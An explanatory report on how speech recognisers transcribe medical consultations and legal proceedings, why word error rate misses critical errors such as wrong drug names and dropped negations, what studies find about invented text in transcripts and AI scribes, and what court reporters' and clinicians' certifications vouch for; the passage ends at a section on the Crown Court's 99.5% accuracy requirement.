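# Certifying speech recognition for medical and legal transcription

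## How speech becomes a transcript, and three meanings of "certified"

A speech recogniser is software that turns recorded or live speech into text. Doctors and lawyers dictate to recognisers, and hospitals, police forces and probation services have begun to use them to transcribe consultations, interviews and meetings. People who later act on the text, such as a pharmacist or a judge, may never hear the original speech. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) reports that the UK Ministry of Justice regularly publishes how many probation meetings its Justice Transcribe system has summarised and roughly how much time that saved, but nothing about accuracy. "Certified" can mean several things when applied to such a transcript, and how useful each kind of certification is depends on where in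 the process the errors arise.

### From microphone to text

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and the recorder measures that voltage thousands of times a second, typically 8,000 times on a telephone line and 16,000 in most speech software. Most recognisers convert these measurements into sound features by cutting the recording into short overlapping windows and computing how much energy each window holds in each frequency band. Whisper, an OpenAI recogniser that many other products build on, processes 30 seconds of sound at a time, with 128 frequency bands and a new 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). Each 30 seconds of speech becomes 3,000 columns of 128 numbers, one column for each window. A word in natural conversation lasts about a quarter of a second, or about 25 columns.

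Sound can go missing before this stage. Many applications place a voice activity detector in front of the recogniser, a small model that decides whether a stretch of audio contains speech. Some discard whatever the detector classes as silence, and no later step can restore words lost this way. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026), putting such a detector in front of Whisper raised errors on whispered English from 10.1% to 51.4% of words.

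A neural network called the encoder then condenses the columns into a shorter series of vectors, each summarising the sound around one moment. In one design, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the model assigns a letter or a "blank" to every time step, and a fixed rule merges repeated letters and then removes the blanks. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the model must place a blank between the two n's of "dinner", or the rule merges them and the output is "diner". Given the sound, the choice at one step does not depend on the letters at other steps, so a CTC model does not learn which words tend to follow which. Developers usually add a separate language model for that. AWS's *Amazon Transcribe*, a public account of Amazon's commercial recogniser, describes this arrangement. The encoder produces probabilities for pieces of text at each moment, a language model scores the candidate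 transcripts, and a search procedure picks the one with the highest score.

Whisper belongs to another family, in which a second network, the decoder, produces the text one piece at a time. If X stands for the sound features and y₁, y₂, … yₙ for the pieces of text, the probability of a whole transcript is a product:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

Each new piece of text depends on both the sound and all the text so far. Many of the newest recognisers use a large language model, trained only on written text, as the decoder. A small connector network converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can process. This has not displaced the older design. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026) reports a small encoder-only recogniser within 0.7% of the most accurate system in its comparison, which contained a language model.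 A hospital buying a recogniser cannot tell from its accuracy which design it uses.

Further processing adds punctuation and capitals (some models produce these directly) and turns "seven" into "7". Another component, the diariser, groups stretches of speech by voice and labels them Speaker 0, Speaker 1 and so on, without identifying the speakers.

An ambient scribe records and transcribes a consultation, then adds one more stage, in which a language model turns the labelled transcript into a clinical note. Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*, point out that a wrong speaker label can turn a patient's complaint into a clinician's finding. *Beyond WER* (2026), which proposes a way to test scribes under clinic noise, raises the concern that a note will look tidy whether or not it is accurate. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note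 in three*, used a panel of AI models to check each suspected error and found at least one failure in 31.3% of 565 notes from three commercial scribes.

### Fluent words that nobody said

The product formula above shows where invented words come from. Each factor depends on both the sound and the preceding text. If a cough or a bad connection wipes out half a second of speech, the sound carries almost no information about the next word, but the preceding text still makes some words far more likely than others, so the decoder outputs a likely one. *NLE* (2026), which proposes a recogniser that edits a draft instead of generating text word by word, describes this as a known weakness of word-by-word generation.

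*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Whisper large-v3. The speaker read "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and the transcript had "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". Nothing in that sentence would make a reader suspicious, but a reader would easily notice the error in another of the paper's examples, where the output repeats "the 1st day of" over and over.

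Researchers call such output hallucination but have not settled on a definition. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) adopts one that covers only fluent text "entirely disconnected from the input". The sea monkeys may not meet that definition, since "go and see" resembles "grow sea". There is no sharp line between mishearing and invention, and a reader of the transcript cannot tell which has happened.

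*Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for the mechanism. It examined the attention weights of a recogniser built on a language model, which set how much each earlier item, whether sound or text, contributes to the next prediction. For words that matched the recording, the weight on sound grew in the deeper layers of the network, while for invented words nearly all the weight was on text in every layer. Disabling the attention components also changed the probability of the invented words more than disabling the network's other main component did. The recogniser was small and the test material was audiobooks, so the result is evidence about how recognisers invent words, not how often they do so in a clinic.

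Audio without speech gives the cleanest test for invented words, because the correct transcript is empty. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) used such clips for that reason. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three recent recognisers produced text for between 25% and 29% of noise-only files, although the developers of a rival method chose the files. AWS states that its recogniser does not produce hallucinated content, but warns in the same document of "spurious words" where a recording has long stretches without speech. Both statements can be true only if "hallucinated" means something narrower than "not spoken", and that distinction matters little to a patient whose record contains a spurious word.

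### Dictation, conversation and the courtroom

People speak more slowly and clearly to machines than to each other, according to Jurafsky and Martin, which makes dictation one of the easier tasks. A radiologist dictating a report is a single speaker, close to the microphone, who knows the vocabulary and can read the result straight away. Dictation also has its own standard of correctness, because the text a speaker wants can differ from the words spoken. Mansoor and colleagues had one person read out 106 scripted messages, then prepared two reference texts, one of what the speaker meant to send and one of what the speaker actually said. The two differed in 85 of the messages, by about 4% of the words. A setting that removes false starts and self-corrections brings a dictated letter closer to what its author wanted, but it would delete part of a witness's testimony.

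People in recorded conversations do not adapt their speech to the recogniser. They interrupt, trail off, talk over one another and use regional forms. Even good equipment does not remove the differences between speakers. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition performance* (2026) reports that a single recogniser's error rate ranged from 3% to 32%, depending on the speaker, on recordings of about five minutes each. Medical consultations are conversations of this kind, often with a relative in the room who answers for the patient.

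Courtroom speech involves more people and longer sessions, and it matters a great deal who said what. *Slots Are Not Speakers* (2026) tested a diariser on four hearings of the Indian Supreme Court, three of them about five hours long, with between 5 and 23 speakers. The diariser found four speakers every time. Adding a step that links stretches of the same voice across a hearing cut the error rate from 82.7% to 24.4% with the same recogniser. This rate counts a word as wrong if it is placed under the wrong speaker. Courts also use dictation, and *Scalable Offline ASR for Command-Style Dictation in Courtrooms* (2025) describes a system for dictating short segments of text during proceedings. An accuracy figure for "legal transcription" could therefore refer to either of two very different tasks.

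### Word error rate

The usual accuracy figure is the word error rate. It requires a reference transcript, the text that scorers take as correct, which careful human listeners normally produce. A program lines up the recogniser's output with the reference using the fewest possible edits and counts substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). With N words in the reference,

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

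Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%.

A doctor says, "Start hydralazine twenty-five milligrams three times a day, no known allergies." N is 11, counting "twenty-five" as one word. The three possible outputs below each contain one error.

| Output | Error | Word error rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start hydroxyzine twenty-five milligrams three times a day, no known allergies | "hydralazine" substituted | 1/11 = 9.1% | An antihistamine in place of a blood-pressure drug |
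| Start hydralazine twenty-five milligrams three times a day, known allergies | "no" deleted | 1/11 = 9.1% | A patient without known allergies now has some on record |
| Start hydralazine twenty-five milligrams three times per day, no known allergies | "a" substituted | 1/11 = 9.1% | None |

The wrong drug and the lost "no" are critical errors, meaning errors that change what a clinician, lawyer or court would do or conclude. The drug error is especially hard to catch by reading the transcript, since twenty-five milligrams three times a day is a plausible dose of either medicine.

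The same problem arises in testimony. Suppose a witness to a disputed will says "I did not see him sign", and the transcript reads "I did see him sign". The error rate is 1/6, or 16.7%, which is higher than for the wrong drug only because the sentence is shorter. If the missing "not" were the only error in a 10,000-word deposition, the transcript's error rate would be 0.01%.

The error count also depends on scoring conventions. Scorers usually standardise spelling, contractions and numbers before comparing, so that "25" and "twenty-five" match. Mansoor and colleagues skipped this step because a person dictating has to deal with the text as the system wrote it. Harrington and colleagues count "some of us" in place of "summer's" as one error, while the standard method counts three.

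The total number of errors also doesn't determine which words are wrong. *A Text-to-Text Alignment Algorithm for Better Evaluation of Modern Speech Recognition Systems* (Borgholt, Havtorn and colleagues, 2025) compares the reference "some things are worth noting" with the output "something worth nothing period". Several alignments give the same total of five errors, and in one of them "worth" counts as an error even though it appears in both texts. This makes little difference to an average, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know how often a recogniser gets a particular word right, such as "hydralazine".

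Some passages have no reference transcript. Harrington and colleagues, working from clean recordings, found 69 stretches of speech that they could not reliably make out. The recogniser supplied words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap. The researchers had to leave all 69 out of their error analysis because they had no correct text to compare against. In a police interview, such passages might be the ones in dispute.

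### Three meanings of "certified"

In the oldest sense of "certified", an authorised person, such as a court reporter, has formally declared that a transcript is an accurate record. The declaration covers one document and identifies who vouches for it. How much checking it implies depends on the court's rules and the signer's habits. If the reporter compared the text with the audio, they had a fair chance of noticing the missing "not".

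An official or professional body can also certify a worker or a product, which means that the reporter or the software met a standard when the body examined it. A white paper on speech recognition from NCRA, the US court reporters' association, mentions state certification and licensing exams of this kind. A pass may be good evidence about later transcripts, provided the exam resembled the work. But the examiners have not seen those transcripts, and a recogniser's pass on dictated letters is little evidence of how well it would transcribe a hearing with 23 speakers.

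In computer science, a certificate is a mathematical statement, attached to an output, of what follows from stated assumptions. It can address quite a narrow question. Many recognisers also print a confidence score beside each word, but even a high score is an estimate without proof. AWS, for instance, derives its scores from the model's own output probabilities and recalibrates them when it updates the model.

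A stability certificate establishes, by proof or with high statistical confidence, that the output stays the same under every perturbation up to a given size. A perturbation is any change to the sound or its digital form, accidental or deliberate. A correctness guarantee is a statistical bound on how often transcripts are wrong for recordings like those tested. Suppose a recogniser wrongly outputs "hydroxyzine" for the drug in the doctor's sentence, and does so again for every slightly noisier copy of the recording. A stability certificate for that word would be valid, but the patient could still get the wrong drug. A correctness guarantee covers such mistakes only as a rate over many recordings, so even a low error rate doesn't rule out a mistake in this one.

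## Errors that change a dose, a diagnosis or a testimony

Word error rate gives a wrong drug name the same weight as a harmless error in the word "per". This matters more because recognisers do worse on names than on ordinary words, and readers often act on names. Spoken street names show the gap clearly, because a sentence such as "I'm on Alemany" gives a recogniser almost no context for guessing the name.

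Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, recorded 78 people in the United States, each saying 29 San Francisco boulevard names after "I'm on". They ran the 2,262 recordings through 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft. They counted any spelling that sounded right as correct, such as "Ceasar" for "Cesar", but the models still got 44% of the names wrong on average. Together AI's *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), a company post about the same recordings, gives an average of 39% and doesn't explain the difference. Both averages include some very small models. Whisper-Large, the largest OpenAI model tested, had an overall word error rate of 14% but got 27% of the street names wrong.

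Lack of context explains only part of this. Some of the models accept written prompts, but telling them to expect an address barely changed their accuracy. Even when the researchers put all 29 street names in the prompt, these models averaged only 76% accuracy, so they still got about one name in four wrong.

Across the 15 models, accuracy also differed by primary language, at 64% for people whose only primary language was English and 46% for people with a different primary language. Only 10 of the 78 participants listed no English among their primary languages. Zhou and colleagues then looked up the transcribed street names from one small model in a mapping service and measured how far each result lay from the street the speaker meant. The average distance was 1.26 miles for the English-only group and 2.4 miles for the other group. Few studies of recognisers go this far in estimating the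 consequences of a wrong word.

### Medical terms and the average

Word error rate is also a poor measure of how well a recogniser handles medical terms. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) scores recognisers separately on a fixed list of 19,373 drug names, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. In 57 mock primary-care consultations, only 2.7% of the words were medical terms. A recogniser that got all of them wrong and everything else right would have a word error rate of about 2.7%, which is lower than the 4.4% that Harrington and colleagues give for the best systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of recognisers.

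A recogniser's error rate on medical terms can differ from its error rate on all words. In Behling's tests on 543 recordings of accented English with many drug names, a small version of Whisper got 23.0% of all words wrong and 30.8% of medical terms. MedASR, a model for physicians' dictation, did better, with 17.9% and 18.6%. But on mock consultations, MedASR got 42.8% of all words wrong, about twice as many as the general-purpose models, while its error rate on medical terms was much the same as theirs. Behling used the simplest decoding method, so these error rates are probably higher than a commercial product's would be, and the differences between the all-word and medical-term rates are more informative.

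A list of terms still misses many errors. Behling's list excludes bare numbers by design, and "no" and "not" aren't medical terms, so a wrong dose or a dropped negation may not change the medical score.

Correcting a transcript after recognition can make drug names much more accurate. *Dictionary-Augmented Large Language Model Postprocessing for Bilingual Code-Switched Medical Speech Recognition* measured character error rates in medical speech that switches between two languages. The rate was 32.3% in the 3,474 utterances that contained a drug name, compared with 23.4% overall. Applying a dictionary and then a language model that corrected the text lowered the rate for the drug utterances to 8.4%, about the same as for the rest. Zhou and colleagues got a much weaker result from listing street names in the prompt, perhaps because the words around a drug name help identify the drug, whereas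 a phrase like "I'm on" doesn't help identify the street.

### Deciding which errors are critical

A program can count wrong words, but a person has to judge which ones are critical, and that judgement depends on who is reading the transcript and why. Harrington and colleagues give the example of "I didn't know that" transcribed as "I don't know that". This error wouldn't matter in most conversations, but it could decide a legal dispute about what someone knew last March.

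*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest attempt to turn this judgement into a measurement. The study used 298 mistranscribed patient utterances, some from real follow-up calls after cataract surgery and the rest from mock primary-care consultations. Two clinicians compared each transcribed utterance with what the patient had said. They judged whether the error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition if they had only the uncorrected transcript. They could answer no, yes with minimal clinical impact, or yes with significant clinical impact.

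The clinicians agreed on 79% of the utterances. They mostly disagreed about whether an error had no impact or a minimal one, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to count only serious errors. Word error rate tracked their judgements poorly. Measures that compare the meaning of two texts did somewhat better, but none was reliable. The researchers deliberately included many badly transcribed utterances, so the proportions in their sample don't show how common critical errors are.

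Ellis and colleagues also tuned a language model to make the same judgement, and on 50 test cases it matched the clinicians' final labels 90% of the time. The two clinicians' first answers matched those labels 94% and 80% of the time, but this comparison favours them a little because they settled the final labels between themselves. With only 50 cases, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 96%. The model may be accurate enough for comparing products, but a hospital that relied on it to catch every dangerous sentence would be taking a large risk.

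### Dictated reports

*A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested dictation, which ought to be the easy case, under favourable conditions. O'Kane read 100 published surgical case reports (32,897 words) aloud in a controlled setting, and the team ran the recordings through eight systems. Two reviewers then classified the errors by hand. They called an error clinically significant if it changed the meaning in a way that isn't obvious at a glance and could affect a patient's care. This is close to the definition of a critical error, but adds the condition that a reader would be likely to miss the error.

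| System | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Reports with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Medical Transcribe | 4,147 | 145 | 68% |
| Dragon Medical One | 3,818 | 177 | 68% |
| Tortus | 3,417 | 143 | 62% |
| Heidi Health | 1,528 | 89 | 54% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 2,811 | 89 | 53% |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | 2,850 | 87 | 48% |
| Whisper | 3,337 | 77 | 44% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe, corrected by GPT-5 | 1,248 | 42 | 30% |

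Only about one error in 27 was clinically significant, but there were so many errors that every system made at least one clinically significant error in a large share of the reports. The total number of errors is also a poor guide to the number of clinically significant ones. Whisper made more than twice as many errors as Heidi Health but fewer clinically significant ones. The difference between the two in the last column could be chance, but a buyer who compared total errors would have thought Whisper far worse. Dragon Medical One, a dictation product trained on healthcare vocabulary, made the most clinically significant errors.

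The reports averaged 329 words, about a page. For four of the systems, each additional 100 words roughly tripled the odds of at least one clinically significant error. The share of affected transcripts therefore depends on document length, and for the same recogniser it would be much lower for short letters than for long operation notes.

The last row of the table shows the results of having GPT-5 proofread the GPT-4o transcripts without the audio. GPT-5 resolved 51 of the 89 clinically significant errors. For instance, it changed "flucocytosine" to "flucloxacillin", the antibiotic that made sense for the infection in the report. It left the other 38 and added four new ones, including "malignant" where the report had "malformation". It often missed wrong numbers, such as "6%" for "60%" in one report. Context can rule out a drug that doesn't exist, but it often doesn't show which of two plausible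 numbers is right. This kind of proofreading is therefore likely to remove the errors that a careful reader would have noticed and leave more of the ones that can only be resolved by checking the recording.

O'Kane was the only speaker in the test, so the results don't show how much the systems' performance varies between speakers. The reports were also full of technical terms, which made them harder to transcribe than a routine letter. Other work has found similar problems. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of earlier studies, reports that recognisers almost never transcribed "metoprolol succinate", a common heart drug, correctly. In radiology, one of the most frequent errors was confusing left and right.

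### Consultations and ambient scribes

Sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" can be among the most important things a patient says in a consultation. According to the same review, recognisers from Google and Amazon got such sounds wrong more than 90% of the time, mostly by dropping or distorting them. If a patient answers "uh-uh" to a question about chest pain, the transcript may not show that the patient said no.

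An ambient scribe then writes a note from this text. *Beyond WER* tested how much a small loss of sound quality damages that note. The study added noise to 272 simulated consultations, transcribed each version with Whisper and had the same language model write a structured note from every transcript. A second language model compared the notes with a list of facts that physicians had checked. Steady background noise, such as the hum of an office or a busy street, raised the word error rate by 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes, meaning notes with at least one error that could plausibly put the patient at risk.

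The examples show how so few extra errors could do so much harm. In one dialogue, "three or four flights" of stairs became "three or four steps", which turns a mild limitation into a severe one. In another, two hours of intense pain became two days, and a third transcript dropped the "don't" from a patient's statement about a rash. Background voices did far more harm than steady noise. Even at the mildest level the researchers tried, 66.9% of the notes were unsafe, compared with 13.6% for the clean recordings. A language model did the final scoring, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The 13.6% figure is still concerning, because those recordings had no added noise.

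Tests of finished products also find errors, though the rates vary widely. Ontario's government had approved 20 AI scribes for healthcare providers to buy. *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, a news account of the auditor general's 2026 review, reports that all 20 had some problem with accuracy or completeness in simple tests. Nine invented patient information, 12 recorded something incorrectly, and 17 missed key details about mental health. The invented information included referrals for blood tests and therapy that nobody had made. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the notes was worth at most 20 of the 530 points used to evaluate the products for purchase, while a company's presence in Ontario was worth up to 159.

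Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports an objection from Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, that the scribes in those tests were several years old and that better systems have since appeared. This is a fair objection to the exact counts, but it doesn't show that the problem has been solved. Heidi Health and Tortus are both scribes, and each made clinically significant errors in more than half of O'Kane's reports. Fox and colleagues, also in 2026, found failures in almost one note in three.

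Some results are more favourable. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care and rated every transcript and note good or excellent. All six left out information, but the evaluators saw no errors in names or numbers. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that also uses video to read the labels on medicine boxes. In simulated medication histories it got only 46 of 2,160 items wrong, about 2%, which is a lower error rate than most. A pharmacist would still want to know which items were wrong, because the 46 included eight wrong drug names, eight wrong strengths or forms (such as 160 mg for 145 mg) and an allergy to prawns recorded as no known allergies.

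An error can also change a diagnosis. *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* reports a mean word error rate of 9.4% over six interviews. In one of them, the interviewer asked the patient to spell "radio" backwards, a quick test of concentration. The patient did it correctly, but the transcript had only three of the five letters, so anyone reading it would conclude that the patient had failed.

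Some errors are too strange to do much harm. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a Dutch-speaking clinic, describes a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). But the same clinic also found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had talked about past cancer treatment. A cardiologist who was in the room would probably notice that error, but another doctor reading the signed note a month later would have little reason to doubt it.

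### Interviews and evidence

There is much less evidence on legal transcription. The Indian Supreme Court test used real hearings, but its error rate doesn't show which mistakes mattered. Nobody seems to have published a count of critical errors in recordings from courts, police interviews or depositions. The nearest substitute is ordinary conversation, which Harrington and colleagues examined in unusual detail.

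The researchers tested a version of Whisper designed to keep hesitations and avoid invented text. They used clean recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, about five minutes each. The system made 1,341 errors, about 10% of the transcript, and 59% of them were substitutions. For each substitution, the researchers judged whether the original meaning survived, whether the new wording made sense in its place, and how similar the two sounded. The meaning was lost in 88.5% of substitutions. In 26.5% of all substitutions, the meaning was lost but the new wording made sense and sounded like what the speaker had said. A reader would have trouble noticing these errors, and there were roughly 210 of them in 65 minutes, or about three a minute.

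Most of these errors would make no difference to a case, but some plainly could, such as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". In 17 places the recogniser swapped one pronoun for another in an otherwise correct passage, as when "both of us" became "both of you". In an interview about who was present at a fight, that error would remove the speaker from the scene. Deletions can be just as serious, and one removed eleven seconds of speech, around 50 words.

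*AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel* (Patrice, 2026) describes *U.S. v. Smith*, a recent case in the Eastern District of Michigan. The government supplied an AI-generated transcript of the defendant's post-arrest interview that included the sentence "But I need to have an attorney here." Judge Terrence Berg listened to the recording and, in a footnote, corrected the sentence to "Do I need to have an attorney here?" The two versions differ by one word in eight. Under American law, a suspect must ask for a lawyer clearly and unambiguously, so the error made a question much closer to a valid request, and the officers had continued the interview.

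The judge could settle the matter because the recording still existed. The judge also noted in the decision that no court reporter had checked the transcript and that it was only an aid for following the audio. In family cases, there may be no recording. In *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, Hilborne (2026) reports a warning from the legal charity JUSTICE about the tools that British social workers use. Ellen Lefley, its deputy legal director, said that some of these tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard.

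Lefley cited Ada Lovelace Institute research that found a social work case in which an AI-generated summary falsely stated that a person had expressed suicidal thoughts. If a court relied on such a statement in deciding whether a child should go into care, and the recording had been deleted, a parent who denied saying it would have no way to prove it. Lefley also raised the opposite risk, that people who know the recording is gone will falsely deny what they did say. The suicidal-thoughts case is a single report about a summary, and it doesn't show how often such errors happen. But even if they are rare, a court can't tell an accurate record from an invented one without the audio.

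### Speakers whom recognisers serve badly

The same product can be reliable for one witness and poor for the next. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) reports error rates for individual speakers on five recognisers, using 100 samples per speaker. One woman whose first language was Arabic had average error rates of 7.9% to 13.6%, depending on the recogniser, while an American woman had rates of 0.2% to 0.8%. First language was only part of the explanation, since one of the men who spoke Arabic had rates of 3.1% to 5.0%. The review of clinical recognisers mentioned earlier also found higher error rates for Black speakers, particularly on filler words, which commercial systems sometimes transcribed wrongly or inserted where none were spoken.

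Speech disorders widen the gap and make it harder to measure. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, tested six commercial services on interviews with 321 people with aphasia and 216 people without it. Aphasia is a language disorder that follows brain damage, often from a stroke. All six services had error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia. Rev AI had the lowest error rates, at 12% for speakers with aphasia and 6% for the others, and Microsoft had the highest, at 17% and 9%. The researchers collected these transcripts in October 2023, so the figures don't describe the companies' current products, but their criticisms of how such audits work are less dated.

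One criticism is that the results depend on how the auditor writes the reference transcript. People with aphasia often repeat words or break off and start again, and the auditor has to decide whether to include this. The decision can change which recogniser scores best. Mei and colleagues scored the same recordings under several rules, and Whisper did significantly better than Amazon when they kept repetitions and broken-off words, but worse when they removed them. All six people with aphasia who answered a question about this preferred the cleanest version, because it came closest to what they had meant to say. But a speech therapist might want every repetition, and so might a court that had to decide how certain a witness sounded.

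Mei and colleagues also object to treating everyone with aphasia as one group. The average error rate was 13% for people who speak fluently but use wrong words or sounds, and 21% for people who struggle to produce words. In global aphasia, the most severe type, it reached 30.5%. Whisper's rank among the six products also fell, from third for the mildest type to last for the most severe. A stroke clinic that chose its recogniser by overall average could easily pick the wrong one for the patients who most need help.

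### Invented text since "Careless Whisper"

Mei and colleagues' final criticism is that word error rate can't separate invented text from ordinary mistakes. If a speaker stutters and the recogniser writes down every repetition, the extra words may count as insertions, just as a made-up sentence would. "Careless Whisper", a 2024 study of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser by Koenecke and colleagues, had drawn attention to invented text. In one example, which Mei and colleagues quote, a speaker described falling ill with "a fairly serious strain of viral something". Whisper added that the speaker had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics", a drug that doesn't exist. According to an Associated Press investigation that Mei and colleagues cite, a medical tool built on Whisper had by then transcribed more than 7 million doctor visits.

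Mei and colleagues checked for invented text by hand and confirmed 56 cases in Whisper's transcripts and none in those of the other five services. The 56 cases make up at least 0.9% of the audio segments, and 53 of them came from speakers with aphasia. Long pauses seem to be a large part of the reason, and a doctor leaves the same kind of pause when listening to a patient's chest. Segments with a greater share of silence were more likely to contain invented text, even after the researchers allowed for background noise and the speaker's age. Making small edits to some of the recordings, such as adding a few seconds of silence, produced still more invented text.

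Since those tests, other recent recognisers have also produced text from noise alone, so the problem no longer looks specific to Whisper. It can be rare on continuous, clean speech. Harrington and colleagues found only one similar case in 65 minutes, a fifteen-word utterance that appeared twice. The larger change is that many products now pass the transcript to a language model, which can add content of its own. The referrals in Ontario and the chemotherapy advice in the cardiology clinic appeared in notes whose underlying transcripts may well have been accurate. Testing the recogniser alone wouldn't catch errors that the language model introduces.

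### From a wrong word to harm

Hardly any of these studies measured harm. Most of the medical ones rated the harm an error could cause if nobody caught it. O'Kane and colleagues graded each clinically significant error on a four-level scale that ends in death, assuming the error stayed in the record and someone acted on it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. They assessed 356 of the notes and rated each error by the harm it might cause if nobody corrected it.

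To estimate how often a transcription error actually hurts someone, one would need something like this:

harmful errors = critical errors × share that survive checking × share that someone acts on × share of those actions that do harm

The studies above estimate the first term, often under artificial conditions. The evidence for the second is fragmentary. Harrington and colleagues mention a pilot study in which fewer than half of the participants corrected wrong place names and pronouns, although the audio was good. They also admit that, despite their training in phonetics, they missed several errors in their own first rounds of checking, and they suspect that reading the recogniser's version influenced what they heard. Critical errors probably survive more often than others because many of them look right. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, the evidence on safety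 came from clinicians who audited their own notes, so it excludes any errors they overlooked.

The last two terms are close to unknown. O'Kane and colleagues cite analyses of malpractice claims in which documentation errors contributed to a patient's injury. These claims can't show how often such errors cause injury, because they include only patients who were hurt, found out why and took legal action. Nobody knows how many similar errors did no harm or never came to light.

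Courts have even less information about these errors. The mistake in *U.S. v. Smith* is public because a judge played the recording and wrote a footnote about it. If everyone in a case works from the transcript, a wrong word can affect a plea or a verdict without anyone noticing the error, and if the recording is gone, nobody can check it later.

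## What court reporters, doctors and regulators vouch for

Most people who read a transcript don't have the recording or the time to play it, so they rely on someone's declaration that the text is accurate. In court that declaration is usually a court reporter's certificate, and in a hospital it is a clinician's signature. Governments also set conditions for the companies and products that make transcripts. These arrangements differ in what the signer declares, how much checking supports the declaration, and who is responsible for mistakes.

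### The certificate on a deposition

In a deposition, a witness answers lawyers' questions under oath before trial, usually in an office with no judge present. Under the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an officer who can administer oaths must preside unless the parties agree otherwise. The court reporter normally fills this role. Rule 28 excludes the parties' relatives, employees and lawyers from it, as well as anyone with a financial interest in the case.

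Rule 30(f) requires the officer to certify in writing that the witness took the oath and that the deposition "accurately records the witness's testimony". It sets no accuracy percentage and doesn't specify how the officer should check the text. LegalFix's *Captioning and certifying depositions* reproduces a similar rule, which requires officials who notarise depositions to certify a "true record" and then sign and seal the certificate.

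The witness can check the text too. Venio Systems' *What Is FRCP Rule 30* explains that if the witness or a party asks before the deposition ends, the witness gets 30 days to review the transcript or recording and submit changes. The officer notes in the certificate whether anyone asked for this review and attaches the changes. Witnesses may change the substance of an answer as well as its form if they give reasons, although courts disagree about how far they may go. Their corrections are therefore weak evidence of the transcriber's accuracy, because a witness who said "I did see him sign" and later regretted it could try to insert a "not".

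Under 28 U.S.C. § 753, federal courts treat a transcript certified by the reporter as correct unless someone shows that it is wrong. The certificate puts the burden of proof on whoever disputes a word, but the transcript's accuracy still depends on the reporter's skill and care.

A certificate also covers only the record its signer made. Washington State Register's *WSR 23-09-021* (2023) quotes a federal court's ruling about a party who wanted to record a deposition with Zoom's record button. The reporter had agreed only to record the testimony in shorthand and declined to certify the video. The court considered certifying the video a job for a certified videographer with the right training. The video might have been more complete than the shorthand record, but no qualified person was there to vouch for it.

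### Drafts that nobody certifies

Some federal court reporters also provide a realtime feed, in which software turns their shorthand keystrokes into text on the lawyers' and judge's screens almost at once. U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* (2022) treats this draft text as a separate kind of document. Every page must carry the words "Realtime Unedited Transcript Only", and the reporter must leave out the certification. Lawyers may not quote the draft as the record or use it for anything that requires a certified transcript. The guide warns that some errors in the draft could change the meaning of testimony. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *Court Reporters* page forbids filing any portion of a draft for any reason.

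Responsibility for errors also differs. In the guide's sample disclaimer, the buyer acknowledges that nobody has edited or proofread the text and promises to cover the reporter against claims arising from anyone's use of it. The federal courts' lawyers advised in 1999 that reporters don't risk personal liability for inaccuracies in a realtime feed. If a reporter employed by the government is negligent, any claim is against the government. Until January 2012, U.S. Courts also required buyers to purchase the certified version of the same pages, but a party can now work from the draft alone.

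The same reporter makes the draft and the certified transcript from the same keystrokes, but has to correct and sign the certified version. Many errors in the draft are obvious, such as the nonsensical word combinations and untranslated shorthand symbols listed in its disclaimer, and a lawyer who comes across one knows to check. A recogniser's raw output is also uncertified, but its errors are harder to notice because it tends to produce wrong sentences that read perfectly well.

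### What 99.5% accuracy allows

Transcription suppliers for the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, must by contract reach 99.5% accuracy, according to *Law Reporting* (Sackman, 2025), a written answer to Parliament from the courts minister. The ministry is aiming for a similar level from AI.

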